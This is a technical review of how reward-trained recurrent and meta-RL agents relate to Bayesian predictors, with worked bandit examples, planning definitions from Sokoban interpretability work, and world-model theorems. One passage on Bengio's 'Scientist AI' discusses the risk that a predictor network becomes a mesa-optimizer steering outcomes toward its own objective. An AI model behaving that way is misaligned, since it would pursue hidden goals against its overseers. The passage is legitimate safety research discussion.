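# Internal planning in reward-trained recurrent and meta-reinforcement-learning agents

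## Training a network to predict and training it to earn reward

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A network trained to predict outputs probabilities for the next observation, and training lowers its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observation that occurred. A network trained to earn reward outputs actions, and training raises its return, the (usually discounted) sum of rewards over an episode.

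There is good theory about the best possible network under each objective, but much less about how a trained network works. A network that earns a high return might hold a probability distribution over the situations it could be in and a rule for turning that distribution into an action. It might also store estimates of future reward or a sequence of intended moves, or compare several such sequences before acting. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, have looked for all of these. Much of their evidence comes from small agents that play slot-machine games, known as bandits, and from a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Networks trained only on log-loss serve as the comparison.

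### The network and the training loop

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a theoretical report from DeepMind, write the network as one function that takes the last observation and the old memory and returns a prediction and a new memory. It helps to split that function in two:

mₜ = g(mₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₁)  (state update)

πₜ = k(mₜ)  (output)

Here m is the hidden state, x is an observation, and π is a probability distribution over the next observation. The weights determine g and k and stay frozen after training, so the network can store what it learns about a new situation only in m.

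Meta-training means training a network on many tasks drawn from a distribution, so that it can adapt to a new task through its memory while its weights stay fixed. In each episode, a task θ is drawn from the distribution P(θ), which serves as a prior, and the hidden state is reset to its standard starting value. The task then generates T observations, and the network predicts each one before it arrives. After a batch of episodes, gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the summed log-loss, and training continues with new tasks.

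The network never receives θ. For example, each episode might use a new coin, with a bias θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network predicts ten flips. If every episode used the same coin, the weights could store its bias and the network would not need its hidden state. Because the coin changes, the network can infer the bias only from the flips so far in the episode.

### The best predictor is a Bayesian one

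Let τ stand for a whole sequence of observations. The expected log-loss averages over tasks and over the sequences that each task produces:

L(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) [−log π(τ)]

The network's probability π(τ) cannot depend on θ, since the network has no access to θ. The sum over tasks therefore collapses into a mixture, P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ), and the loss becomes

L(π) = −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ π)

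H(P) is the entropy of the mixture, which no choice of weights can change. KL(P ‖ π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π lies from P. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when π equals P, so the minimiser gives every sequence its mixture probability. For a next-step prediction, divide the probability of the history h followed by x by the probability of h alone:

π(x | h) = P(hx) / P(h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) P(x | θ, h)

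The second equality is Bayes' rule. P(θ | h) is the posterior over tasks given the history, also known as the belief state. The average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by this posterior, is the posterior predictive distribution.

The loss contains no posterior, but training on it still produces Bayesian predictions because of how the training data are distributed. Among all the training episodes that open with heads, heads, tails, coins of each bias occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. A network therefore only has to match how often heads comes next in those episodes to make the Bayesian prediction.

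The coin makes this concrete. A coin of bias θ produces two heads and a tail, in a given order, with probability θ²(1−θ). Under the uniform prior the probability that the next flip is heads is

∫θ³(1−θ)dθ / ∫θ²(1−θ)dθ = (1/20) / (1/12) = 3/5

In general, the best prediction for the probability of heads is (n_H + 1) / (n_H + n_T + 2), where n_H and n_T count the heads and tails so far. After two heads and one tail, predicting the raw frequency, 2/3, gives an average loss of about 0.683 nats (log-loss in natural logarithms), against 0.673 for the best prediction. The raw frequency does far worse in other cases. After three heads in a row, it gives tails zero probability, so the loss is infinite if a tail follows, which happens one time in five.

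The formula depends only on the numbers of heads and tails. HHT, HTH and THH all give 3/5, and they lead to the same predictions after any further flips. The pair of counts is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything in the history that is relevant to the prediction and nothing else. Ten flips can produce 1,024 sequences but only eleven pairs of counts. An ideal predictor is thus a small state machine with a node for each pair of counts, an arrow for each head or tail, and a prediction at each node.

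Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells (a standard recurrent unit with gated memory) on 1,000 batches of 100 ten-flip episodes and projected its hidden states onto two dimensions. The states formed a lattice much like the ideal one. They compared the two by eye, on one small network, and later work measured such matches quantitatively. Minimizing log-loss does not require a minimal machine. A network can represent HT and TH as different states without increasing its loss, and Ortega and colleagues note that runs from different random starting weights can produce different machines. The derivation guarantees nothing about sequences longer than those in training.

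The derivation also assumes that the architecture can represent the minimiser and that training finds it, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The difficulty depends partly on the tasks. When many histories require the same prediction, as with coins, the network has few distinct cases to learn. In the worst case, every history requires its own prediction, and the number of cases grows exponentially with sequence length.

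### The best earner is Bayes-optimal

Now let the network act. Its output becomes a policy, a distribution over actions, and its input includes the last action and the last reward. Meta-training on reward raises

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | θ, π]

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The Bayes-optimal policy is, by definition, the policy with the highest expected return under the prior over tasks, among all policies that see only the history. J is exactly that expected return. A network that attains the maximum is therefore Bayes-optimal, and the proof ends there.

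The form of the solution takes more explaining. Let Q(h, a) be the value of action a after history h: the expected future reward if every later action is the best available. Leaving out the discount, as Ortega and colleagues do,

Q(h, a) = Σ_o P(o | h, a) [r + max_a′ Q(hao, a′)]

where o is the next observation, r the reward that comes with it, and hao the lengthened history. The Bayes-optimal policy picks the action with the largest Q. The term P(o | h, a) is a posterior predictive again, the same average over tasks as before. So the predictor's distribution reappears inside the agent's solution, wrapped in a maximisation that runs to the end of the episode and that counts what an action reveals as well as what it pays. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) attaches the same conditions to the approximation as in the prediction case: an expressive enough network, and an optimiser that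 finds the global optimum.

The formula allows a reward-trained agent to hold less information than a predictor, because the sufficient statistic depends on what the network has to output. Suppose the network earns a point for each correct call of the next coin flip. The best call is whichever side has come up more often, so the network only needs the difference between the counts. It can treat five heads and four tails the same as a single head, now and after any further flips, without losing reward. A predictor has to distinguish these histories because the probability of heads is 6/11 after the first and 2/3 after the second.

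A network's predictions don't affect how coins land, so its training data are right from the first batch. An agent's actions do affect its observations, and the optimal policy that would generate the right data does not exist yet when training begins. Ortega and colleagues handle this by starting with a random policy and gradually making it less random, so that the Q estimates have time to form before the agent settles on particular actions. The agent also gets less feedback, since each update to the value estimates concerns only the action the agent took.

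A network can also learn to act without a reward objective. Ortega and colleagues describe an agent trained with log-loss to predict the actions of an expert who is told the task. At its optimum, this agent performs Thompson sampling, taking each action with the posterior probability that the expert would take it. Its behaviour is adaptive and often good, but not Bayes-optimal. Comparisons between "predictors" and "agents" can therefore confuse the effect of changing what the network outputs with the effect of changing what training optimises.

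### Meta-RL and RL²

Two groups implemented the reward version in 2016. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) adapted an older method in which a recurrent network receives the correct answer to the previous step as an extra input. They replaced that answer with the previous action and the reward it brought, trained the network on return, and called the approach deep meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL). The plain form is usually called RL², the name Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave it. A slow reinforcement-learning algorithm tunes the weights, and the network's activations then run a second, fast algorithm.

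In Duan and colleagues' version, the network receives the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of a game. It plays several games in each environment, and its hidden state carries over between games and resets only when the environment changes. Training maximizes the total reward across all these games, so in their maze task a slow first game that locates the target can increase the total by making later games faster.

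Wang and colleagues tested their agent on a two-armed bandit, which is close to the coin task with wages. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a hidden probability, drawn uniformly for each episode, and the agent makes 100 pulls. After 20,000 training episodes, they froze the weights of a 48-unit LSTM and measured its regret, the expected reward it lost by not always pulling the better arm. Its regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling and UCB, a rule that adds a bonus for rarely tried arms, but higher than that of the Gittins index, a Bayesian rule that is optimal for endless bandits with discounted reward. When they removed the reward from the input, performance fell to chance, as it must if the agent adapts through its memory. The regret figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because they average the best five of 100 sampled training settings.

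On bandit problems with five arms and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' agent collected an average reward of 78.7, against 78.3 for an approximate Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls it fell behind, at 438.9 against 463.7, where random pulling earned about 250. They then trained the same architecture by supervised learning to copy the Gittins rule's choices, and it matched the rule. So the network could represent the better strategy, but training on reward had failed to find it. A reward-trained agent may therefore lack a structure because training failed to find it, even where the objective calls for it.

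Wang and colleagues trained their network with an actor-critic algorithm, in which a second output estimates future reward and the estimate is used to improve the policy. An agent trained this way will represent value somewhere because it is trained to estimate it, so finding value in its activations does not by itself show that its choices depend on that representation.

### Plans and search

Bandits test inference far more than foresight, while Sokoban mainly tests foresight. The player sees the whole board and nothing is random, so there is no hidden task to infer. Sokoban is hard because a push can be irreversible, and one bad push early on can make the level unsolvable.

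The equation for Q defines the best action in terms of future rewards up to the end of the episode. A network can output this action without looking ahead if training has taught it a direct mapping from hidden state to action. Good play is therefore weak evidence of planning, so researchers have had to define planning in terms of what happens inside the network.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions. Any agent that goes on acting has such a sequence ahead of it, so the definition that carries weight is that of a causally represented plan. It has two conditions, and both concern a probe, a simple model such as a logistic regression that reads the network's activations:

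- Prediction: given the current activations and a possible future state of the environment, the probe gives the action the agent will take there, with sufficient accuracy on average.
- Causality: when an experimenter edits the activations so that the probe's reading changes, the agent's later action changes to match.

In Sokoban, the future state might be "a box stands on this square", and the probe might predict the direction in which the agent will push the box. Accurate prediction alone wouldn't show that the agent uses this information, since activations can contain information that the rest of the network ignores. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute a solution from the board on its own.

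Search requires more. Taufeeque and colleagues define it as a process that generates several complete or partial candidate plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The evaluation may use rough heuristics, but there must be competing plans.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. As evidence of evaluation, they accept signs that the agent avoids bad plans or improves them. The agent can make its predictions by any means. An older definition requires it to consult an explicit world model, a component that simulates the environment. MuZero meets that definition because it runs a tree search over a model it has learned. Bush and colleagues do not require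 a world model because model-free agents lack one by construction and would fail the older definition however they worked inside.

That last standard for planning is less strict than one that requires search. An agent would meet Bush and colleagues' standard if it planned one route for a box, detected that a wall blocked the route and planned another, even if it never compared two plans and chose the better one.

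### Why the source of planning matters

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals in it. One of its two main parts is a network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior predictive, like the 3/5 above but on a vastly larger scale and with training losses other than plain log-loss. Training would not reward the network for the effects of its answers, and its memory would be reset at every query. The case for such a system weakens if planning toward outcomes can arise without reward, which might happen in at least two ways. First, predicting a strong Sokoban player's moves may require much the same lookahead as playing. Second, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think it plausible that networks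 trained to imitate human text take on human drives. Their design has the network treat such text as evidence that someone said something. They hold that forecasting an agent's plans differs from choosing outputs to bring about a result. They also argue that harmful steering would need a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare among networks at any given level of loss and which training does not favour. They do not resolve the worry that a trained network could be an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, which itself pursues an objective by internal optimisation. Their safety bound rests on assumptions about how training distributes networks, and nobody has yet checked these on a Scientist AI because no full one exists. Researchers can, however, look for plans inside small networks trained on log-loss or on reward.

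## What acting well requires beyond an accurate posterior

A network that has the exact posterior over tasks, as perfect log-loss training would ensure, must still turn that posterior into an action to earn reward. This is difficult because an action affects both the next reward and what the agent will know afterwards.

### The Bellman equation over beliefs

The equation for Q in the previous section ran over whole histories. The belief state is a sufficient statistic, so it can take the history's place. For a bandit with n pulls left and belief b,

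Qₙ(b, a) = Σ_o P(o | b, a) [r(o) + Vₙ₋₁(b′)]

Vₙ(b) = maxₐ Qₙ(b, a),  V₀ = 0

where b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after arm a produces outcome o. In a maze, the visible position would stand beside b in every term.

A good predictor already supplies two parts of the equation, the posterior predictive P(o | b, a) and the state update from b to b′. It doesn't compute the maximum over actions, because it has no actions to choose between, and it doesn't compute V(b′), the value of the updated belief. To use the equation, an agent must have the value of every belief it might come to hold before the outcome is known, whereas a predictor updates once, on the outcome that arrives.

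V(b′) accounts for the value of information. An outcome is worth learning only if it could change a later choice. If the agent would pull the same arm next whatever the outcome, the average of V over the possible updated beliefs equals V at the current belief, so exploring gains nothing.

### A bandit worked in full

Arm A gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.55. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability that has a uniform prior, so its expected reward is 0.50. The agent has two pulls.

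Pulling A twice earns 1.10. If the agent starts with B, it earns 0.50 on average and then has a choice. After a success, B's expected payout rises to 2/3, so the agent pulls B again. After a failure it falls to 1/3, so the agent switches to A. Each case occurs half the time, which gives

0.50 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108

B is the better first pull, although A pays more on that pull.

With three pulls, choosing A every time earns 1.65 on average, and the best plan that starts with A earns 1.658. The best plan that starts with B earns 1.725. Its first pull earns 0.50 on average. If that pull succeeds, the best plan is to pull B again, then stay with B if it succeeds and switch to A if it fails, which earns 1.35 over the two remaining pulls. If the first pull fails, pulling A twice earns 1.10. The first pull is equally likely to succeed or fail, so the total is 0.50 + ½ × 1.35 + ½ × 1.10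 = 1.725.

Three agents with the same posterior can play this game differently. A greedy agent starts with A, the arm with the higher expected payout now. Thompson sampling draws one value for B's payout probability from the posterior and acts as if that value were true. A draw from the uniform prior exceeds 0.55 with probability 0.45, so Thompson sampling starts with B 45% of the time. The Bayes-optimal agent always starts with B.

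| Agent | First pull | Return, two pulls | Return, three pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A | 1.100 | 1.650 |
| Thompson sampling | B with probability 0.45 | 1.074 | 1.634 |
| Bayes-optimal | B | 1.108 | 1.725 |

Thompson sampling does worse than greed here because it ignores how many pulls remain. It may try B on the last pull, when the agent can no longer use what it learns. Over a long game Thompson sampling does better. Its average payout per pull approaches 0.651, the average payout of whichever arm is better, while the greedy agent never learns about B and keeps averaging 0.55. Ortega and colleagues point out that a Thompson sampling agent can also keep switching strategies if it updates its posterior after every step, and that updating only between episodes avoids this.

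The two-pull game also shows why reward can be a weak training signal. The best plan earns 0.008 more than the greedy one on average, while the return of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.7. An experimenter comparing the two plans would need roughly 15,000 games of each before the gap equalled one standard error. Log-loss, by contrast, gives the network a graded error on every outcome. An agent may therefore learn the right posterior but still play greedily, because the extra reward for planning is hard to detect in training.

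### Storing look-ahead in the weights

The calculation above went through future outcomes by hand, but an agent can play the same way without going through them. The clearest demonstration is a result the statistician John Gittins proved in the 1970s.

Suppose an agent can choose between an uncertain arm and a known arm that gives a fixed reward λ per pull. The agent should try the uncertain arm if λ is low and choose the known arm if λ is high. The break-even λ measures the uncertain arm's value, including the value of learning about it. For an arm with a uniform prior, the break-even λ with one pull left is the arm's mean, 0.50. With two pulls left it is 5/9, or 0.556, just above arm A's 0.55, and with three it is 13/22, or 0.591. The break-even λ in an endless discounted game is called the Gittins index, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it is about 0.70. After a single failure, the arm's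 expected reward is 0.33, but its index is still about 0.50.

Gittins showed that in such a game, pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal if the arms are independent and change only when pulled. An arm's index depends only on that arm's successes and failures, so the agent can compute each index separately.

The saving is enormous. In a game with two arms and 100 pulls, the combined counts for both arms can take about 4.6 million values. With five arms they can take about 47 trillion. Yet one arm's pair of counts can take only 5,151 values, however many arms there are, and the index varies smoothly across them, so a small network can approximate it without an entry for each. (With a fixed number of pulls the index rule is only approximately optimal, and a network would also do well to track the pulls remaining.)

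A network can learn such a rule in training without anyone programming it. In Ortega and colleagues' procedure, the network outputs an estimated value for each action, and each update moves the estimate for the chosen action toward the reward received plus the estimate for the next action. The value of a good last pull first raises the estimate for the pull before it, then, in later episodes, the estimate for the pull before that. The look-ahead is spread over thousands of training episodes. At run time, the network updates its counts and outputs a value for each arm.

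The bandit agents of the previous section may therefore explore near-optimally without comparing possible futures while playing. For example, Duan and colleagues' network matched the Gittins rule after supervised training to copy it, and that training only required the network to map histories to choices.

### When storage runs out

Index rules depend on being able to value each arm separately. If pulling one arm gives information about another, the agent instead needs a value for each joint belief about the arms. Ortega and colleagues describe a worst case in which every history requires a different response, so no shortcut is available.

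Sokoban poses a different version of the problem. Each arrangement of walls, boxes and targets is a separate state, and moving one wall by one square can turn a good push into one that makes the level unsolvable. Averaging over similar boards is therefore risky. The agent is also tested on levels it never saw in training, and no feasible network could store a correct move for every possible board.

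Computing at decision time avoids this by considering only the states that can follow from the present one, but the number of possible sequences can still grow quickly. In a two-armed bandit each pull has two arms and two outcomes, so three pulls give 64 sequences and twenty give about a trillion. Sokoban is easier in one respect, because each move has a single outcome and there is nothing to average over, although solutions can be long. Look-ahead is most useful where the dynamics are simple enough to simulate with little computation and the states are too varied to store.

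Most practical systems look some way ahead and use a stored value for whatever lies beyond, as MuZero does in its tree search. There is no reason to expect a trained recurrent network to rely only on lookahead or only on stored values. Giving the network more time should reveal the difference, because extra computation may improve a calculation still in progress but not a finished stored rule.

### What reward allows an agent to forget

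In the cases so far, the reward objective has added to what an agent must compute, but it can also reduce it. In the earlier coin-flip example, the agent needed only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails to call the flips.

The three-pull bandit is an extreme case. The Bayes-optimal policy is to pull B until it fails, then pull A for the rest of the game. An agent following it only has to remember one bit, whether B has failed yet. A network that had to predict B's payout after any possible history would need six beliefs, one for each pair of success and failure counts that can arise before the last pull. An agent with the one-bit memory earns the full 1.725, even though it can't work out B's payout probability after one success and one failure.

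How much a trained agent forgets also depends on the training method. An actor-critic network has to estimate future reward as well as choose actions. In this game the expected future reward takes five different values along the optimal path (1.725, 1.35, 1.10, 0.75 and 0.55), so estimating it requires distinctions that choosing an arm does not. The reward objective, like log-loss, also does not penalise keeping extra information. A later section examines the evidence on whether trained agents discard parts of the belief.

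An agent that forgets part of its history can do worse when the task changes. Suppose A's payout drops to 0.45 and the game is otherwise the same. After a success followed by a failure, B's expected payout is 0.50, so B is now the better last pull. After a failure on the first pull, A is still better. The one-bit agent cannot distinguish these cases and will switch to A in both. An agent that keeps the full counts could choose correctly at either payout. An agent that has to do well at many tasks therefore has reason to keep information that an agent with one task can discard.

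### Competence at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a policy which does well enough on a rich set of goals determines the environment's transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) to within a stated error. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and they define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities.

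The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities must stay fixed over time, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state in full and its policy is deterministic. It receives a goal as an input. A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues chain such goals into sequences and join sequences with "or". The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent is competent to depth n with failure rate δ if, on every goal up to that depth, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Then for every transition one can extract an estimate P̂ with

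|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. The agent must take action a in state s ten times, and it bets that a possible result s′ will follow either at most r times or more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of these bets. If the true probability P of s′ is 0.3, the better bet for r = 2 is "more than two", with a 0.62 chance of success, and the better bet for r = 3 is "at most three", with a 0.65 chance. An optimal agent therefore switches bets between r = 2 and r = 3, and someone who sees only where it switches can infer that P lies between roughly 0.26 and 0.36. More trials narrow this range. A less competent agent may switch at slightly the wrong place, which widens it.

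For an optimal agent with n = 51, the error is at most 0.1 for a transition with probability P = 0.5, and at most about 0.02 for one with P = 0.01. The second bound is twice the transition's probability, so the agent need not know that the transition exists. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons or imperfect performance can get by with sparse models that cover the common transitions.

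Short-sighted goals are an exception. If the agent has to reach the goal state immediately after its first action, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals places no informative bound on the probabilities. In the bandit, an agent with one pull left needs to know that B is worth less than A, but not by how much.

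They also tried the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the bound above is vacuous for these agents. The recovered model's average error still fell as goal depth n increased, at about the predicted rate of 1/√n. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small synthetic environment.

I think the theorem tells us less about the inside of an agent than the paper's title suggests, because "contains" means that the policy determines the model. A vast table listing the right action for each history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions, so it would contain a world model in the same sense. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

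Replies to the theorem have mostly extended it, and in doing so have shown what it depends on. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the policy to be random and the state to be partly hidden. The failure rate must then stay below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two bets by tossing a fair coin always gets at least half the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also needs far fewer goals, each joining only two sequences.

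Cifuentes points out that, when extended to hidden states, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. After the first action, an optimal agent can wander at random until it happens to reach s and take a, as often as required, so it needs its knowledge only to choose the first action. The goals are thus close to direct tests of whether the agent knows P(s′ | s, a), which makes it less surprising that an agent that does well on them has this knowledge. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false, and that an optimal agent may need no knowledge of the underlying world if goals refer to what it observes instead of the hidden state.

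Two other papers relax the competence condition. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the worst-case bound with an average over a set of diagnostic goals and also allows random policies. The model it recovers covers the effects of the agent's actions but not counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on a particular occasion had the agent acted differently. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) drops the requirement of competence on all reachable goals. The same policy can then perform within the bound under a different model of the environment, so the policy no longer identifies the true one. The remaining guarantee covers only particular transitions, such as bottlenecks, where the agent is close to optimal.

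An agent needs more knowledge to handle changes in its environment than changes in its goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) compares the theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that keeps its regret low across many interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues explain that the two results differ because transition probabilities can be enough to plan toward any goal without determining which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

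None of these theorems covers a bandit or Sokoban agent trained on a single reward, because it takes no goal as input and nobody has shown that it is competent at a wide range of goals. The one-bit bandit player is optimal at its task but has no usable model of arm B. Experiments on such an agent would be needed to show that it contains a world model.

### Changing the decision rule through training

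Bayes-optimal agents maximise expected return, so they are indifferent between a certain return of 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, obtained agents with other attitudes to uncertainty by changing the experience that meta-training generates.

An agent can be trained to be sensitive to risk by making the training environment depend on the agent's own value estimates. If T(o | a) is the natural probability of an outcome and V̂(o) is the agent's estimate of its value, the environment draws outcomes with probability proportional to T(o | a) exp(βV̂(o)). With a negative β, outcomes that the agent values highly occur less often than they naturally would. To first order in β, the agent learns to value an action at its mean plus β times its variance. With β = −1, it values an even chance of 1 or nothing at 0.27 instead of 0.50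 (the approximation gives 0.25).

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested risk sensitivity in recurrent agents choosing between two urns of ten marbles, where a green marble paid 1, a red one cost 1 and a white one paid nothing. At test, one urn held only white marbles. Agents trained with a risk parameter β of −1 chose it most of the time, even over many mixed urns with a positive expected payout, while agents trained with positive β leaned toward the mixed urn. Agents trained with β = 0 were nearly risk-neutral, and the researchers tentatively attributed the remaining deviation to training noise or overestimated values.

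A risk-averse agent of this kind can be described in two ways that fit its choices equally well. It might hold accurate beliefs and subtract a penalty for variance, or it might maximise expected reward under pessimistic beliefs that were accurate in the rigged environment where it was trained. Telling these apart would require looking at its activations.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A Bayes-optimal agent treats it like any other uncertainty, by averaging over a prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents to respond to it differently. They first trained 20 value networks on urns with red, green and white marbles. The networks gave similar estimates for familiar urns, and their estimates diverged more as the number of marbles of an unseen colour rose. A further policy then learned to act on the mean and spread of these estimates, using urns that also contained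 blue marbles. The agent later avoided urns with yellow marbles, a colour new to the whole system, if blue marbles had reduced its reward in training, and sought them out if blue marbles had increased it. In a grid world, the same training made agents collect more or fewer grey marbles, also a new colour, and the cautious agents missed some of the green marbles they were seeking.

The two results differ in how much the designers built in. An ordinary recurrent agent became risk-averse when only its training experience was altered. Sensitivity to ambiguity needed an ensemble to detect novelty and a separate policy to act on it, and the experiments don't show whether a single network trained on reward would develop a similar sensitivity.

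## Predictors and bandit agents compared as state machines

Determining whether a reward-trained agent holds the same beliefs as a predictor requires examining its activations. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained some networks to predict and others to maximize reward, then used the same method to compare both kinds with ideal Bayesian agents. The study is six years old and its networks are tiny, but it measured a resemblance that earlier work had judged by visual inspection.

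The comparison uses 14 tasks whose ideal solutions are known. Ten are prediction tasks, three with coins, three with variables that have three possible outcomes, two with exponentially distributed quantities and two with Gaussian ones. The other four are two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 0 or 1 and two with Gaussian rewards. Every episode lasts 20 steps. The ideal agent for each task needs to remember only two to four numbers, such as the counts of successes and failures on each arm of a 0-or-1 bandit.

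All the networks had an encoder layer followed by an LSTM and a decoder layer. Each layer had 32 units in the predictors and 256 in the bandit agents. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, so the predictors' state has 64 numbers and the bandit agents' has 512. Mikulik and colleagues chose these widths after preliminary runs in which small networks learned the prediction tasks well enough but the bandit tasks needed larger ones.

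The predictors minimised log-loss for 10 million steps, and their gradients ran back through the whole episode. The bandit agents maximised discounted reward for 100 million steps under IMPALA, a policy-gradient algorithm that also trains a value estimate, and their gradients ran back only five steps. A difference between the two groups therefore can't be attributed to the objective alone.

### When one machine simulates another

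Like the ideal agent, a recurrent network with frozen weights and a fixed starting state is a state machine. Computer scientists have a standard relation for comparing such machines. Machine M simulates machine N if some map φ takes every state of N to a state of M and meets two conditions:

- Transitions: if N moves from state s to state s′ on some input, M moves from φ(s) to φ(s′) on the same input.
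- Outputs: for every state s and every input, N in state s and M in state φ(s) produce the same output.

If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Suppose one machine predicts coin flips from the counts of heads and tails, and another stores the full list of flips and computes the same predictions from it. The counting machine can simulate the listing machine, because φ can send both heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads to "two heads, one tail". The listing machine can't simulate the counting machine, because a map from counts to lists would have to send "two heads, one tail" to different lists depending on the order of the flips. The listing machine's state is therefore a sufficient statistic, but not a minimal one.

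### The approximate test

Real networks have continuous states and never match an ideal machine exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how nearly each machine simulates the other. For each task they took these steps:

1. They fed the same inputs to the network and the ideal agent over 500 episodes and recorded both sequences of states. In the bandits, the trained network chose the arms, and the ideal agent received the resulting actions and rewards.
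2. They projected the network's state onto its first few principal components, the directions along which it varies most. They kept as many components as the ideal agent has numbers, and rescaled each to unit variance. After training, these few components held 88% to 97% of the variance.
3. They trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to map one agent's projected state to the other's, once in each direction.
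4. On 500 new episodes they computed the state dissimilarity D_s, the mean squared error between the mapped state and the state that the target agent actually reached.
5. They also computed the output dissimilarity D_o, which compares the original agent's output with the output that the other agent produces from the mapped state.

Because of the rescaling, guessing the average state every time would give a D_s of about 1, and a D_s of 0.03 means the map leaves about 3% of the variance unexplained.

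An ideal agent's state has two to four numbers, while the network's has 64 or 512. To put the ideal agent's state into the network, they set the leading components of the network's state to the values that the map gave and every other component to its average over the episodes.

For predictors, D_o is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. For bandit agents, it is the difference in expected reward. Several policies can be equally good, so comparing action probabilities would penalise differences that don't affect reward.

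### Behaviour and convergence

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. For a coin with a uniform prior, the divergence between the two sets of predictions, summed over 20 flips, was 3.18 nats before training and 0.006 after. In the 0-or-1 bandit with uniform priors, the gap in reward fell from 0.109 to 0.005, and in the other bandits the final gap was between 0.002 and 0.010. All figures are medians over ten training runs.

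The bandit figures must be averages per pull, although the formula in the paper sums over the episode. A player who ignores the outcomes earns 10 rewards in 20 pulls on average, while one who tries each arm once and then stays with the better one earns 11.5. An untrained network should therefore fall short by far more than 0.109 over a whole game. If so, the trained agent's gap is about a tenth of a reward per game.

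Mikulik and colleagues also tracked ten training runs per task, each from different random starting weights. At regular intervals, they computed the behavioural distance between every pair of runs and between each run and the ideal agent. The runs differed early in training, then approached the ideal behaviour along similar paths. Behaviour at some time steps in the episode approached the optimum sooner than at others. Networks trained on 20 steps also stayed close to the ideal when they ran for 30. Feedforward networks that saw only the last few steps did much worse, so matching the ideal agent depends on memory.

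Ten runs that behave alike may still work differently inside. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, compares independently trained networks by their outputs, hidden-state dynamics and weights. Larger networks were more alike on all three. Those networks were not bandit agents, but width could have a similar effect here. The bandit agents are eight times as wide as the predictors, which could make them look more uniform regardless of the objective.

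### The two directions disagree

The table gives D_s and D_o for five of the tasks, before and after training. "Network to ideal" means the map translates the network's state into the ideal agent's state, and the ideal agent then produces the output. D_o is in nats per step for predictors and reward per pull for bandits.

| Task | D_s, network to ideal | D_o, network to ideal | D_s, ideal to network | D_o, ideal to network |
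|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, uniform prior | 0.343 → 0.031 | 0.162 → 0.0006 | 0.209 → 0.015 | 0.152 → 0.030 |
| Three outcomes, uniform prior | 0.091 → 0.014 | 0.194 → 0.001 | 0.085 → 0.005 | 0.176 → 0.010 |
| Gaussian, prior mean 1 | 0.214 → 0.011 | 4.567 → 0.013 | 0.015 → 0.006 | 1.277 → 0.746 |
| 0-or-1 bandit, uniform priors | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.114 → 0.002 | 0.061 → 0.021 | 0.045 → 0.104 |
| Gaussian bandit, wide prior | 0.061 → 0.038 | 0.419 → 0.011 | 0.052 → 0.018 | 0.438 → 0.430 |

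For both objectives, translating the network's state into counts and giving those counts to the ideal agent yields nearly the same output as the network's own.

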